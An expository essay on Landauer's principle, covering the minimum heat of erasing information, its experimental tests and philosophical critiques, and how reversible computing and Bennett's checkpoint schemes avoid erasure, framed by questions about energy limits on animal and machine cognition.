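# The Energy Cost of Computation and the Limits It Sets on Cognition

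## What would a physical floor on thinking be?

Anything that processes information is a physical object, and running it uses energy that ends up as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed that some of this heat is unavoidable because a device that erases a piece of information must release at least a small, calculable amount of heat into its surroundings. Most physicists accept the claim and trace it to the second law of thermodynamics, though a few philosophers of physics dispute the argument for it.

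The amount is minute, but an animal or a robot has limited energy. If each step of a computation requires a minimum amount of energy, there may be a limit to how detailed a picture of the world the animal or robot can keep up to date, and to how far ahead it can plan. Whether this follows also depends on several other quantities, which account for most of the difficulty.

"Cognition" needs a definition that covers both animals and machines. Biologists often use a broad one by the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who defines cognition as whatever lets an animal take in information from its surroundings, process it, store it and act on it. *The cognitive cell* extends this to bacteria, while *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* restricts it to processing by neurons. For a question about energy, the useful core is computation that serves prediction and choice, whether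 or not the system is conscious. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* similarly defines cognition as the use of information to regulate behaviour, with no brain required, and treats sentience as a separate capacity.

### An agent in a maze

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the Bell Laboratories mathematician who founded information theory, built a mechanical mouse named Theseus that could learn its way through a maze. MIT Technology Review's *Mighty mouse* describes the mechanism. The mouse was a small piece of wood with a bar magnet inside and copper whiskers in front. The maze had 25 squares and metal walls that Shannon could rearrange. Under the floor were an electromagnet on a motorised carriage, which pulled the mouse along, and a set of telephone relays, which are switches operated by electric current. Each time the whiskers touched a wall, a relay flipped from on to off and the mouse turned 90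 degrees clockwise, until it reached a brass piece of cheese. When Shannon put it back in the maze, the relays steered it to the cheese without a mistake in 18 seconds.

Theseus and its relays together make about the simplest system one could call an agent, meaning one that takes in observations, keeps an internal state and chooses actions that affect how well it does. A relay with two positions stores one bit, Shannon's unit for a single yes or no. MIT Technology Review's *Of mice men and computers* recounts that he introduced the unit in 1948.

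Suppose the squares lie five by five. There are then 40 places inside the maze where two squares meet and a wall may or may not stand. If each wall is as likely to be there as not, independently of the others, the maze has 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, about a trillion, and an entropy of 40 bits. Entropy measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. In bits it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each state and the sum runs over all of them. It falls when some states are likelier than others: if Shannon put up a wall in nine places out of ten, each place would contribute only 0.47 bits. Wolpert (2019), in *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics*, sets out this definition (with natural logarithms) and the companion notion of mutual information, which is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. Before the first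 run, the relays tell you nothing about the maze. Afterwards they tell you at most 40 bits, and usually fewer, because the mouse records only the squares it passes through.

The relays then hold a crude world model, the part of an agent's internal state that lets it predict what its environment will do, including in response to its own actions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of this sort and run them to anticipate events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed account of how the physical world changes from state to state, made with limited computing power. The agent gets only partial observations of the world, uses them to update its belief about the world's current state, and then uses the model to predict the result of each available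 action.

Theseus has the map but hardly plans. The relays for the mouse's current square determine its next move, and nothing in the machine compares one route with another. Psychologists long disagreed about whether a rat does any more than this. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, a favourite analogy among stimulus-response theorists was a telephone switchboard that connects incoming sensations to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman thought this account hopelessly poor and argued that the rat has a cognitive map. Later recordings from rats' brains support his view. When a rat reaches a difficult junction, it often stops and looks down each of the alternatives. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* describes an experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus that normally fire when the rat is at a particular spot. During these pauses, the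 cells for spots further along each route fired in sequence. It looks very much as though the rat was trying out the routes in its head.

An agent's planning depth is the number of steps ahead over which it compares courses of action, and its branching factor is the average number of options it considers at each step. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d courses of action to compare, so the number grows exponentially with depth. Agents rarely compare them all. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe a common compromise in which an animal or a machine simulates the future to a limited depth and relies on habit, meaning values it has already learned, beyond that point.

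### The Landauer bound as a number

Heat is energy in the random motion of atoms and molecules. At absolute temperature T the natural unit of energy for that motion is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which NIST's *2022 CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Constants of Physics and Chemistry* (2024) lists as 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Landauer bound is this figure times the natural logarithm of 2:

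kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin.

The physical floor on thinking would be the least heat a device can release when it erases one bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. At room temperature, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, would be enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at this limit.

Erasure is any operation that sends several possible states to one, so that nobody could recover the earlier state from the result. When Shannon moves the walls, Theseus's old relay positions become useless, and a reset that turns all 40 relays on, whatever their earlier positions, erases them. If each relay was equally likely to be on or off, the reset must release at least 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If the relays have less than one bit of entropy each, the minimum is proportionally smaller. In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*,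 Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) give the general rule that the drop in entropy sets the minimum for any device.

Recording the maze, however, need not erase anything if the relays all start at "on", because they are then blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove an idealised version of this: an agent with n blank bits can copy n bits of structure from its environment while releasing arbitrarily little heat. But someone had to prepare the blank bits. An agent that goes from maze to maze with the same 40 relays has to clear them each time, which releases heat. This is a closed cycle, in which the agent reuses its memory and returns it to its starting condition, and it is the case where the Landauer bound firmly applies to learning.

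### Three meanings of "floor"

A physical floor on thinking can mean the minimum energy needed for each elementary operation, the minimum needed for a whole task, or a limit on how much cognition an agent's energy supply can support. Writers on the subject readily switch between these meanings.

The Landauer bound is a floor on the energy dissipated by a single operation, and it applies only to operations that erase information. Flipping a relay to its opposite position erases nothing, because the old position can be inferred from the new one, so the bound sets no minimum energy for the flip.

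A task floor is the least energy needed to complete a particular job. In *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), reversible steps require no energy, and the minimum for getting from input to output is counted in the bits that the process irreversibly uses up or erases. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) calculates the floor for fitting a straight line to data as temperature times the fall in the computer's entropy over the calculation, assuming the hardware is otherwise ideal. A task can also be a way of behaving, such as answering a stream of inputs when each answer depends on what came before. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) finds that, for a given strategy of this kind, a classical agent must release some heat beyond Landauer's limit with each decision, and that an agent with quantum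 memory can release less. A task floor therefore depends on the type of machine as well as the task.

The floor doesn't obviously track the difficulty of the task either. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2019) considers Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. It derives the least heat with which a universal machine, one that can run any program, can produce a desired output when the input can be chosen to minimize heat. This minimum never exceeds a fixed constant, however complicated the output. Intuitively, discarding information generates heat, and a program with nothing superfluous in it has nothing to discard. (However, the heat is infinite when averaged over the input distribution that wastes the least.) The minimum heat for a world model therefore need not be high just because the model is intricate.

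An energy-budget limit applies to the agent as a whole. An agent gets a limited amount of energy each second from food, sunlight or a battery, and because computing requires some minimum energy, this supply limits how much cognition it can support. Wolpert (2015), in *Extending Landauer's Bound from Bit Erasure to Arbitrary Computation*, argues that for a computer in repeated use the minimum work depends only on the logical computation. The paper uses this to relate the flow of usable energy into an organism, a robot or a biosphere to the most computation it can do per unit of time. Takahashi and Hayashi derive a similar limit for learning. In a closed cycle, and under some assumptions about how the learner exchanges heat and information with its surroundings, an agent that releases heat Q can acquire at most Q/(kT ln 2) bits of structure about its environment. Takahashi and Hayashi call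 this a yardstick far beyond current hardware, which seems right.

### From joules to foresight

*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) goes directly from the per-operation floor to an energy-budget limit. It divides an agent's maximum power by kT ln 2 and treats the result, over a given stretch of time, as a cap on the Kolmogorov complexity of any change in the agent's internal state, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the change. Li concludes from this cap that agents must represent the world in discrete symbols that they can combine, or else overheat.

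But for an agent with one watt, the cap is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits each second, enough for a description that fills more than forty exabytes. A limit that loose forces little economy on any agent. The cap also depends on equating complexity with erased bits, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's result counts against that. Li has a better argument for coarse descriptions, which doesn't use thermodynamics. Raw observations almost never recur exactly, so an agent that did not group them could never gather statistics on what its actions do.

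To get from joules to cognition one has to fill in what lies between. Let E be the energy available, c the average number of bits erased per operation, and w the energy that the hardware wastes per operation on top of the minimum. Then the agent can carry out

N = E / (c kT ln 2 + w)

operations. If w is much larger than c kT ln 2, the Landauer bound has next to no influence on N. In present computers it is much larger, partly because they must finish in a reasonable time, and Wolpert and colleagues go so far as to call the bound "almost useless" for analysing real machines. Take a robot that keeps a map of a billion bits and overwrites all of it a thousand times a second. At the bound this would take about three billionths of a watt. On hardware that spends a billion times the bound per erased bit, the same map takes three watts, which a small robot would certainly notice. In that case it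 is the hardware that limits the map.

How much model detail or planning depth N operations provide depends heavily on the method. In a 25-square maze with up to three ways on from each square, a robot that listed every path of 15 steps might have to consider 3¹⁵ of them, over 14 million. If it instead marked each square the first time its search got there, and never searched onward from the same square twice, it would expand at most 25 squares and then have at most 25 marks to clear. People take shortcuts too, though less systematic ones. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes proposals that they drop a whole branch as soon as it looks unpromising, or sample a few routes and ignore the rest. N has a clear meaning for a digital computer but a rather unclear one for the brain of a rat or a person, because, as Wolpert and colleagues note, there is no consensus on how to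 define which computation an arbitrary physical system is carrying out.

Finally, an agent that is able to think more may gain nothing from it. Once the rat knows which arm of the maze holds the food, pausing longer at the junction only delays its meal. The general rule, which artificial intelligence researchers developed as rational metareasoning, is to carry out a computation only when its expected benefit outweighs the time and other resources it uses. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people follow this rule, using more than 12 million online games. For each position, they used a chess program to estimate how much searching 15 moves deep, instead of one, improved the choice of move. Players thought for longer where the deeper search made more difference, and the tendency was stronger among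 better players. They were limited by time on the clock, which they would have had to ration just as carefully if thinking used no energy.

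## Must erasing information cost energy?

The argument for the Landauer bound relies on the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall on average. Adding up the work done in erasing a single bit very slowly shows where the number kT ln 2 comes from.

### Erasing one bit

A bit can be stored in the position of a microscopic particle in a fluid at temperature T. The particle can settle in either of two low-energy wells separated by a higher-energy barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1. As long as the barrier is much higher than kT, the jostling of the fluid almost never knocks the particle across, so the bit stays stored. Erasing the bit means bringing the particle into the left well whichever side it started on. The same sequence of operations has to work in both cases, because a machine that measured the particle's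 position and acted on the result would hold a record of the bit somewhere else.

In one such sequence, the operator first lowers the barrier until the particle can cross freely. The operator then slowly raises the floor of the right well, so the particle spends less and less time there. When the particle is practically never on the right, the operator puts the barrier back and then lowers the right well to its original level.

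Suppose the floor of the right well is at height ε, measured as an energy. Raising it a little further, by dε, takes work dε if the particle is in that well and no work if it isn't. Because the floor rises slowly, the particle has time to reach thermal equilibrium at every height, and in equilibrium its chance of being on the right is 1/(1 + e^(ε/kT)). The average work for the whole rise is therefore

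W = ∫₀^∞ dε / (1 + e^(ε/kT)) = kT ln 2.

The other steps require no work in this idealised picture, because the particle is almost never on top of the barrier when the barrier moves, and the right well is empty when it comes back down. The particle also ends with the same average energy it had at the start, so all the work has gone into the fluid as heat. If the operator moves quickly, the particle lags behind equilibrium and is on the right more often than the formula gives, which increases the work. Despite its title, *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (2026) treats kT ln 2 as a universal lower limit, which erasures approach only as they become extremely slow.

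This calculation covers one procedure, but the second law implies that no other procedure can do better. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, give the argument for the same double well. Before erasure, the memory has two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards it has only one possible state, so its entropy is zero. The fluid must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. Absorbing heat Q at temperature T raises the fluid's entropy by Q/T, so Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and Q at least kT ln 2.

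### Entropy rather than bits

Nothing in the second-law argument depends on there being exactly two states. In its modern form the bound is

Q ≥ T (S_before − S_after),

where S is the entropy of the system in joules per kelvin.

David Reeb and Michael Wolf, two mathematical physicists, sharpened this inequality into an equation in 2014. They assumed surroundings that start in equilibrium at temperature T and share no information with the system. The heat is then

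Q = T (S_before − S_after) + kT (I + D).

Here I is the mutual information between the system and its surroundings at the end of the process, and D measures how far the process has pushed the surroundings from equilibrium (both use natural logarithms). Neither can be negative, so the inequality follows.

A biased bit, such as one that is 1 with probability 0.1, has only 0.47 bits of entropy, so the least heat for erasing it is 0.47 of the full bound, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. The sequence above would not reach this minimum, because lowering the barrier between two level wells lets the particle spread evenly over both. This destroys the bias, and the operator must then do the full kT ln 2 of work to raise the right-hand floor.

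To use the bias, the operator has to leave the barrier up at first and raise the right well to 2.2 kT. At that height, a particle free to cross would be on the right a tenth of the time. The particle is already there in one case out of ten, so this step takes 0.220 kT of work on average. Lowering the barrier now doesn't change the odds, and raising the right well the rest of the way takes another 0.105 kT. The total, 0.325 kT, is 0.47 of kT ln 2. This saving requires a device designed with knowledge of the data's statistics, since a machine that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely uses the full kT ln 2 for every bit.

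The entropy in the formula is also the physical entropy of the whole memory device, which need not match the number of bits it stores. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* describes an experiment that erased a bit in wells of unequal size, where the average work can be less than kT ln 2. Suppose the particle is equally likely to be in a narrow well or in one twice as wide, and erasure always leaves it in the wide one. Half the time, erasure doubles the particle's room, so its entropy falls by only half a bit on average, and the minimum heat is half the Landauer bound. But an agent that reuses its memory has to squeeze the particle into the narrow well half the time to write the next random bit. Each squeeze takes kT ln 2 of work, which brings the average over the closed cycle back to the full bound.

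### The demon's memory

The idea that information and heat are connected goes back to a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1867. As Bérut and colleagues retell it, a tiny intelligent creature, known as Maxwell's demon, watches the molecules of a gas in two chambers at the same temperature. It opens and closes a trap door between the chambers to collect the fast molecules on one side and the slow ones on the other. One chamber becomes hot and the other cold, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. The demon seems to have reduced the entropy of the gas without doing any work.

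In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, finds out which half the molecule is in, and lets it push the partition into the empty half as a piston. A one-molecule gas in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so as the volume slowly doubles the molecule does work

∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

and it draws the energy for this from the heat of its surroundings. The box is then as it was at the start, and the demon can begin again. If that were the whole story, anyone could run an engine off the warmth of the air.

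Szilard thought that the measurement must generate enough entropy to save the second law, and Léon Brillouin argued the same in the 1950s. Landauer, who was studying the least power a computer needs, concluded that the unavoidable energy use comes from erasure. In 1982 Charles Bennett, his colleague at IBM, applied this idea to the demon. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) summarises his argument, which Oliver Penrose had reached independently. A demon can in principle measure without doing any work, but after each round its memory holds one bit, left or right. The demon must erase that bit to return to its starting condition, and the erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which cancels the gain.

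A demon with a large blank memory could run its engine until the memory was full before it had to use energy to erase anything. The engine would use up blank memory much as other engines use up fuel.

### Single bits in the laboratory

Nobody tested the bound directly for about fifty years, because the heat is far too small to measure with a thermometer at room temperature and the test requires controlling the energy landscape of a single microscopic object. Jun and colleagues credit the eventual breakthrough partly to Ken Sekimoto's method of calculating the heat from the object's path and the forces on it. The calculated heat excludes the much larger amount of energy used by the lasers, cameras and computers.

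A group in Lyon, working with theorists in Germany, carried out the first such test in 2012, and Bérut and colleagues later gave the full account. Their one-bit memory was a silica bead, two micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, which created two wells for the bead. At full laser power, the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it unaided. To erase the bit, the experimenters turned the laser down until the barrier was about 2.2 kT, moved the whole cell so that the flow of water dragged the bead towards the chosen well, and then turned the laser up again.

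*A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the ideal start as a bead equally likely to be in either well, which gives it an entropy of k ln 2. In practice, Bérut and colleagues started the bead in a known well, but they started it equally often in each and ran the same procedure without using that knowledge. The average heat released fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time they spent dragging the bead. By their fit, dragging for ten seconds released about 1.5 kT, and infinitely slow erasure would release 0.72 kT, close to the expected 0.69 kT.

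This result has some weaknesses. The bead did not always end in the intended well, and the figure of 0.72 kT is an average over only the runs in which it did. The group also did not measure the heat released while the barrier was moving. They argued that this heat averages to zero because the barrier moves slowly.

Jun and colleagues removed most of these difficulties with a feedback trap. Their particle, 200 nanometres across, drifted in a thin layer of liquid under a microscope. Every ten milliseconds, a computer read its position from a camera image and applied an electric force equal to the one a double well would exert. Because the wells existed only in the computer's program, the experimenters could give them any shape, and they chose a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to prevent accidental hops. In a control run, they raised and lowered the barrier in the same way but never tilted the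 wells, so the particle had two possible positions both before and after, and no information was lost.

When extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, full erasure required 0.71 ± 0.03 kT and the control required 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control links the energy use to merging two states into one rather than to handling the particle in general. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) reports a similar result from electronics, where moving charge across a resistor without erasing known information dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

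In both bead experiments, some individual erasures used less energy than the bound, and in some the bead absorbed heat. This happens because random kicks from the fluid occasionally supply the work. The bound applies to the average over many erasures, so an agent erasing a billion bits could not stay below it by luck.

In 2016 Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested the bound on something closer to computer memory than beads in water. They slowly reset nanoscale magnets, which are miniature versions of the bits on a hard disk, and reported that this dissipated about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, about 45 per cent above the bound. *Experimental test of Landauer's principle in single-bit operations on nanomagnetic memory bits* calls this consistent with the bound because the difference lies within two standard deviations of the experimental uncertainty. The result can fairly be read as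 loose agreement.

In a different kind of test, published in *Nature Physics* in 2025, Stefan Aimet and colleagues used an ultracold gas of atoms whose collective motion obeys the equations of a quantum field. They suddenly changed the conditions and reconstructed the state of the gas as it evolved. They treated one part of the gas as the system and the rest as its surroundings, which let them calculate the separate terms in Reeb and Wolf's equation, including the mutual information between the two parts. The terms behaved as theory predicts. The experiment extends tests of the general relation between heat and entropy to many interacting quantum particles, but it adds little to the evidence about memory because the researchers did not erase a stored bit.

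Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) report the most recent and most publicised result in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*. They used a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. A magnetic field can pass through such a film in a vortex, a thin tube with a current circulating around it. A vortex tends to stick at defects, and two sticking points a few nanometres apart form a double well. The team rocked the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and used a magnetic sensor on the tip of a probe to record how far its motion lagged behind the push. From the lag and the calculated force, they worked out the energy lost in each cycle. In one pair of wells, the loss was as low as four times the Landauer bound, which is 4 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 kelvin.

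Those cycles were not erasures, because under a steady back-and-forth drive the vortex always starts in a known well, whereas an erasure must work from either well. To estimate the work of an erasure, Fridman and colleagues simulated a single tilt that starts with the vortex in a random well. They found that when the drive is fast compared with the vortex's own hopping, this takes a quarter of the work of a full cycle, because a full cycle contains two hops and an erasure needs one hop only half the time. Their estimate for a working memory bit at 150,000 cycles a second is about five times the bound. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* quotes Yonathan Anahory, who led the study with Fridman, saying that such a bit "can run at approximately five times Landauer's limit", but JNS adds that the measurements do not directly demonstrate erasure at that level.

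The referees disagreed about how much the experiment had established. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, one of the three recommended against publishing even the final version, objecting that the team had inferred the force, displacement and work instead of observing them. This referee wanted to see the vortex pushed into one well and staying there, and its hopping change with temperature. The team declined both requests, because the microscope drifts too much for the first and changing the temperature would also alter the wells. Another referee thought the work sound. The bead experiments also inferred their heat, so inference alone seems a weak objection, but in those experiments researchers could at least watch the bead arrive in the chosen well.

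The wells that came closest to the bound also make poor memory. Fridman and colleagues found that the vortex hopped between them spontaneously thousands of times a second, so a bit would last less than a millisecond. When the drive was slower than this hopping, the measured work per cycle fell below the Landauer bound. This doesn't violate the bound, because a vortex that has time to randomise stores no information, and it takes back from its surroundings the entropy it had just given up. In the simulated erasure, the work stayed above the bound at every speed, but the simulation has ordinary thermal physics built in, which almost guarantees that outcome. The vortex result is therefore an estimate of how good a device might be, not a further test of the principle.

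### Why cooling does not help

Five times the bound at 4.2 kelvin is about 2 × 10⁻²² joules, a fourteenth of the bound at room temperature. It seems that an agent could therefore use less energy than the room-temperature bound by keeping its memory cold.

The trouble is that the heat has to go somewhere. An erasure at a low temperature T_c releases at least kT_c ln 2 into the cold device, which would gradually warm up if nothing removed this heat. A refrigerator can move it to a room at the higher temperature T_h, but the second law also governs refrigerators. The entropy that leaves the cold side has to arrive, undiminished, on the warm side, and the same entropy requires more heat at a higher temperature. The least work for moving heat Q in this way is Q(T_h/T_c − 1). The total for one erasure is then

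kT_c ln 2 + kT_c ln 2 (T_h/T_c − 1) = kT_h ln 2.

The minimum total energy for erasure and cooling does not depend on the low temperature. With a room at 300 kelvin, the erasure takes 0.04 × 10⁻²¹ joules and a perfect refrigerator takes another 2.83 × 10⁻²¹, which add up to the room-temperature bound of 2.87 × 10⁻²¹. If the erasure takes more than its minimum, the total rises in proportion, so a vortex bit at five times its own bound would need at least five times the room-temperature bound. Real refrigerators need more work than perfect ones. TechRadar points out that the university's claim of a million-fold advantage over conventional computers leaves out refrigeration.

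Cold hardware may still be worth having, because superconductors waste very little energy per operation and quantum computers need the cold anyway. But the bound depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally ends up, so it would be lower only for an agent with naturally colder surroundings, perhaps later, when the universe is colder.

### Do the proofs assume what they should show?

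*Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* maintains that the principle follows rigorously from statistical physics and hardly needs experimental support. John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued for more than two decades that the usual proofs are much weaker than this suggests.

One of his objections, which he developed with John Earman in the late 1990s, is that using erasure to explain the demon's failure is circular. If we assume that the second law holds for the demon and its memory, the demon must fail, and erasure adds nothing to the explanation. If we don't assume this, we can't use the law to prove that erasure requires energy.

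When a cell stores a random bit, its particle is confined to one well, but it can move between both wells once the barrier is down. The textbook entropy of k ln 2 applies to the particle that can move between wells, and in *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005) Norton argued that the proofs illegitimately assign it to the confined particle as well. On his view, a cell that holds random data has no more thermodynamic entropy than one that holds a known 0. The heat in the standard procedure comes from lowering the barrier, which lets the particle spread irreversibly into twice the space. Another procedure might avoid this step, and defenders of the principle have to show that none can.

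In his 2003 reply to the circularity objection, Bennett largely conceded that Landauer's principle is a consequence or restatement of the second law. He still thought it useful because it corrected the long-standing belief that the demon must dissipate energy to make its measurements. He also distinguished erasing random data from erasing known data. If the bit is random and no copy exists, a slow erasure moves entropy from the memory to the surroundings and leaves the total unchanged. If the machine has another record of the bit, it can use that record to reset the memory without dissipating energy, so using the standard procedure instead wastes kT ln 2.

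James Ladyman, Stuart Presnell, Anthony Short and Berry Groisman offered a more general proof in 2007, using Szilard's engine. Suppose a machine could reset a bit using less than kT ln 2 of work. Its memory could record which side of a box a molecule is on, the molecule's expansion could then supply kT ln 2 of work, and the machine could reset the memory using less than that. The cycle would turn heat into work on average with no other effect, which the second law forbids. The proof needs no assumption about how the machine works or the entropy of random data, so it partly meets Norton's demand for generality. Norton answered in 2011 that one could combine the idealised steps in this proof into an erasure that requires no work, which would make the proof inconsistent. Ladyman and Katie Robertson denied in 2013 that the steps could be combined in that way.

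The experiments do little to settle this question. All the direct erasures with beads lower a barrier and then push the bead to one side. Norton agrees that this procedure requires kT ln 2 of energy, but doubts that every possible procedure must. Reeb and Wolf's equation addresses that doubt more directly because it applies to any process. Its derivation doesn't assume the second law, only the laws of quantum mechanics and surroundings that start in equilibrium and share no information with the memory. One could still ask why surroundings should start that way, but that question applies to all of thermodynamics, not just to erasure. To erase with less energy, an agent would need surroundings unlike any ordinary air or water, or a way to break the second law. So the existence of a minimum seems about as secure as the second law.

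Norton made another argument in 2013, which would raise the minimum. He argued that thermal jostling affects anything as small as a single molecule so strongly that driving it from one stage of a process to the next always creates entropy, whether or not the step erases information. For a 95 per cent chance that a step has gone through, he put this entropy at about 3k, over four times Landauer's k ln 2. The figure of 0.05 kT from Jun and colleagues' control run is not clearly a counterexample, because it includes only the work done on the particle and leaves out the camera, computer and electrodes that kept the process on course. If Norton is right about the apparatus, even a computation that erases nothing creates entropy at every step.

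## Can a computation avoid erasing information?

The Landauer bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle run on far less energy. In 1973, Charles Bennett proved that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing its intermediate results, given enough time and memory. This is surprising because calculating seems to consist largely of discarding information. For example, the sum of 3 and 4 is 7, but nobody can tell from the 7 alone whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 5 and 2.

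### Gates that run both ways

Computers are made of logic gates, which turn a few input bits into output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. Two random input bits have 2 bits of entropy and the output has only 0.81, so a gate that replaces its inputs with its output loses 1.19 bits. At 300 kelvin, it must release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat.

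An operation is logically reversible if its input can always be recovered from its output. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, is reversible. An exclusive-OR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, is not, but an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by SoylentNews describes a simple way to make it reversible. The gate keeps one of its inputs as a second output, and the other input can then be worked out from the two outputs.

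The same repair fails for AND, because if the input it keeps is 0, the result is 0 whatever the other input was. The computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli solved this in 1980 with a gate that has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits alone and flips the third if both of them are 1:

(a, b, c) → (a, b, c ⊕ ab),

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-OR. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b:

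| Before (a, b, c) | After (a, b, a AND b) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

No two rows end in the same state, and a second Toffoli gate returns each row to its starting state. If the third bit starts at 1, the gate computes NOT-AND, from which engineers can build any logic circuit. Reversible gates can therefore compute anything that ordinary gates can. But each gate needs a blank bit to write on and leaves its inputs behind.

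### Bennett's method

A long calculation would produce many such leftovers. According to SoylentNews, Landauer considered reversible computing impractical because they would soon fill the memory. Clearing it would release the heat that the computer had so far avoided releasing.

Bennett's solution has three stages. The computer first runs the calculation forwards and records whatever it needs to undo each step. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally it runs the calculation backwards, removing the record of each step as it undoes that step. At the end the memory holds the input and the answer and is otherwise blank. The procedure takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation. Bennett proved that it works for any Turing machine, and so for any program.

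If a computer keeps only the answer, it must also remove the input. The minimum heat for this depends on how uncertain the input remains once the answer is known. For example, sorting a list of 1,000 different names in random order loses their original order, which takes about 8,530 bits to record. A computer that keeps only the sorted list must erase those bits, whatever sorting method it uses. If the answer determines the input, as an encrypted message does for anyone with the key, the computer can use Bennett's method again to calculate the input from the answer and cancel the stored copy. A computer that keeps the input can also clear the answer without erasing any information.

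The minimum heat a computer must release to do a task therefore depends on the input or output it discards, not on the number of steps. The robot that listed all 3¹⁵ paths through a maze would erase over 14 million bits if it overwrote one bit for each path. If it searched reversibly, only the chosen path would remain, which takes at most 24 bits to store. After following the path, the robot could reversibly clear those bits too by computing the path again from the same map, unless new observations had overwritten the map.

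### Trading time for memory

Bennett's first method uses a lot of memory because it records every step. A processor that took a billion steps a second and recorded one bit for each would fill almost 11 terabytes in a day.

In 1989 Bennett published a more economical scheme. It divides the calculation into equal segments and stores the computer's complete state at the end of some of them, as a checkpoint. To clear a checkpoint without erasing it, the computer has to recompute it from an earlier one that is still in memory. For four segments the schedule is:

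| Step | Action | Checkpoints in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | compute 1 from the start | 1 |
| 2 | compute 2 from 1 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | clear 1 from the start | 2 |
| 4 | compute 3 from 2 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | compute 4 from 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | clear 3 from 2 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | compute 1 from the start | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | clear 2 from 1 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | clear 1 from the start | 4 |

The computer does the first half, then the second half, and then undoes the first half. Each half follows the same pattern on a smaller scale, so every doubling of the calculation triples the work. In general, 2ⁿ segments take 3ⁿ segment-steps and at most n + 1 stored states besides the starting one. For 1,024 segments, n is 10, and the computer needs 11 stored states and 59,049 segment-steps, about 58 times the work of an ordinary run. (Inside each segment it uses the 1973 method, which roughly doubles the work again.)

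Fifty-eight times the work is a steep price, but a little more memory brings it down quickly. The computer can split the calculation into more than two parts at each level:

| How the 1,024 segments are split | Stored states | Segment-steps | Work compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| in 2, ten times over | 11 | 59,049 | 58 |
| in 4, five times over | 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| in 32, twice over | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
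| all at once | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2.0 |

The extra steps also use energy, because no real gate is perfect. The schedule with 11 stored states would save energy only if a reversible step lost less than 1/58 as much energy as an ordinary step.

Ming Li and Paul Vitányi later showed that no checkpoint schedule can store substantially fewer states than Bennett's. But in 2000 Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp found a way to do without checkpoints. In an ordinary computation each state leads to exactly one next state, but several states can lead to the same one, so the states that lead to a given result form a branching tree. Their reversible machine walks around the whole tree, much as you can explore a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. Each position on the walk determines both the next and the previous one, so the machine needs no record of where it has been, and its memory use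 stays within a constant factor of the ordinary computation's.

However, the tree may contain huge numbers of states that the original computation never visits, so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the memory. Compromises between this method and Bennett's exist, but no known general method keeps both time and memory within a constant factor of the original. Nobody has ruled out such a method.

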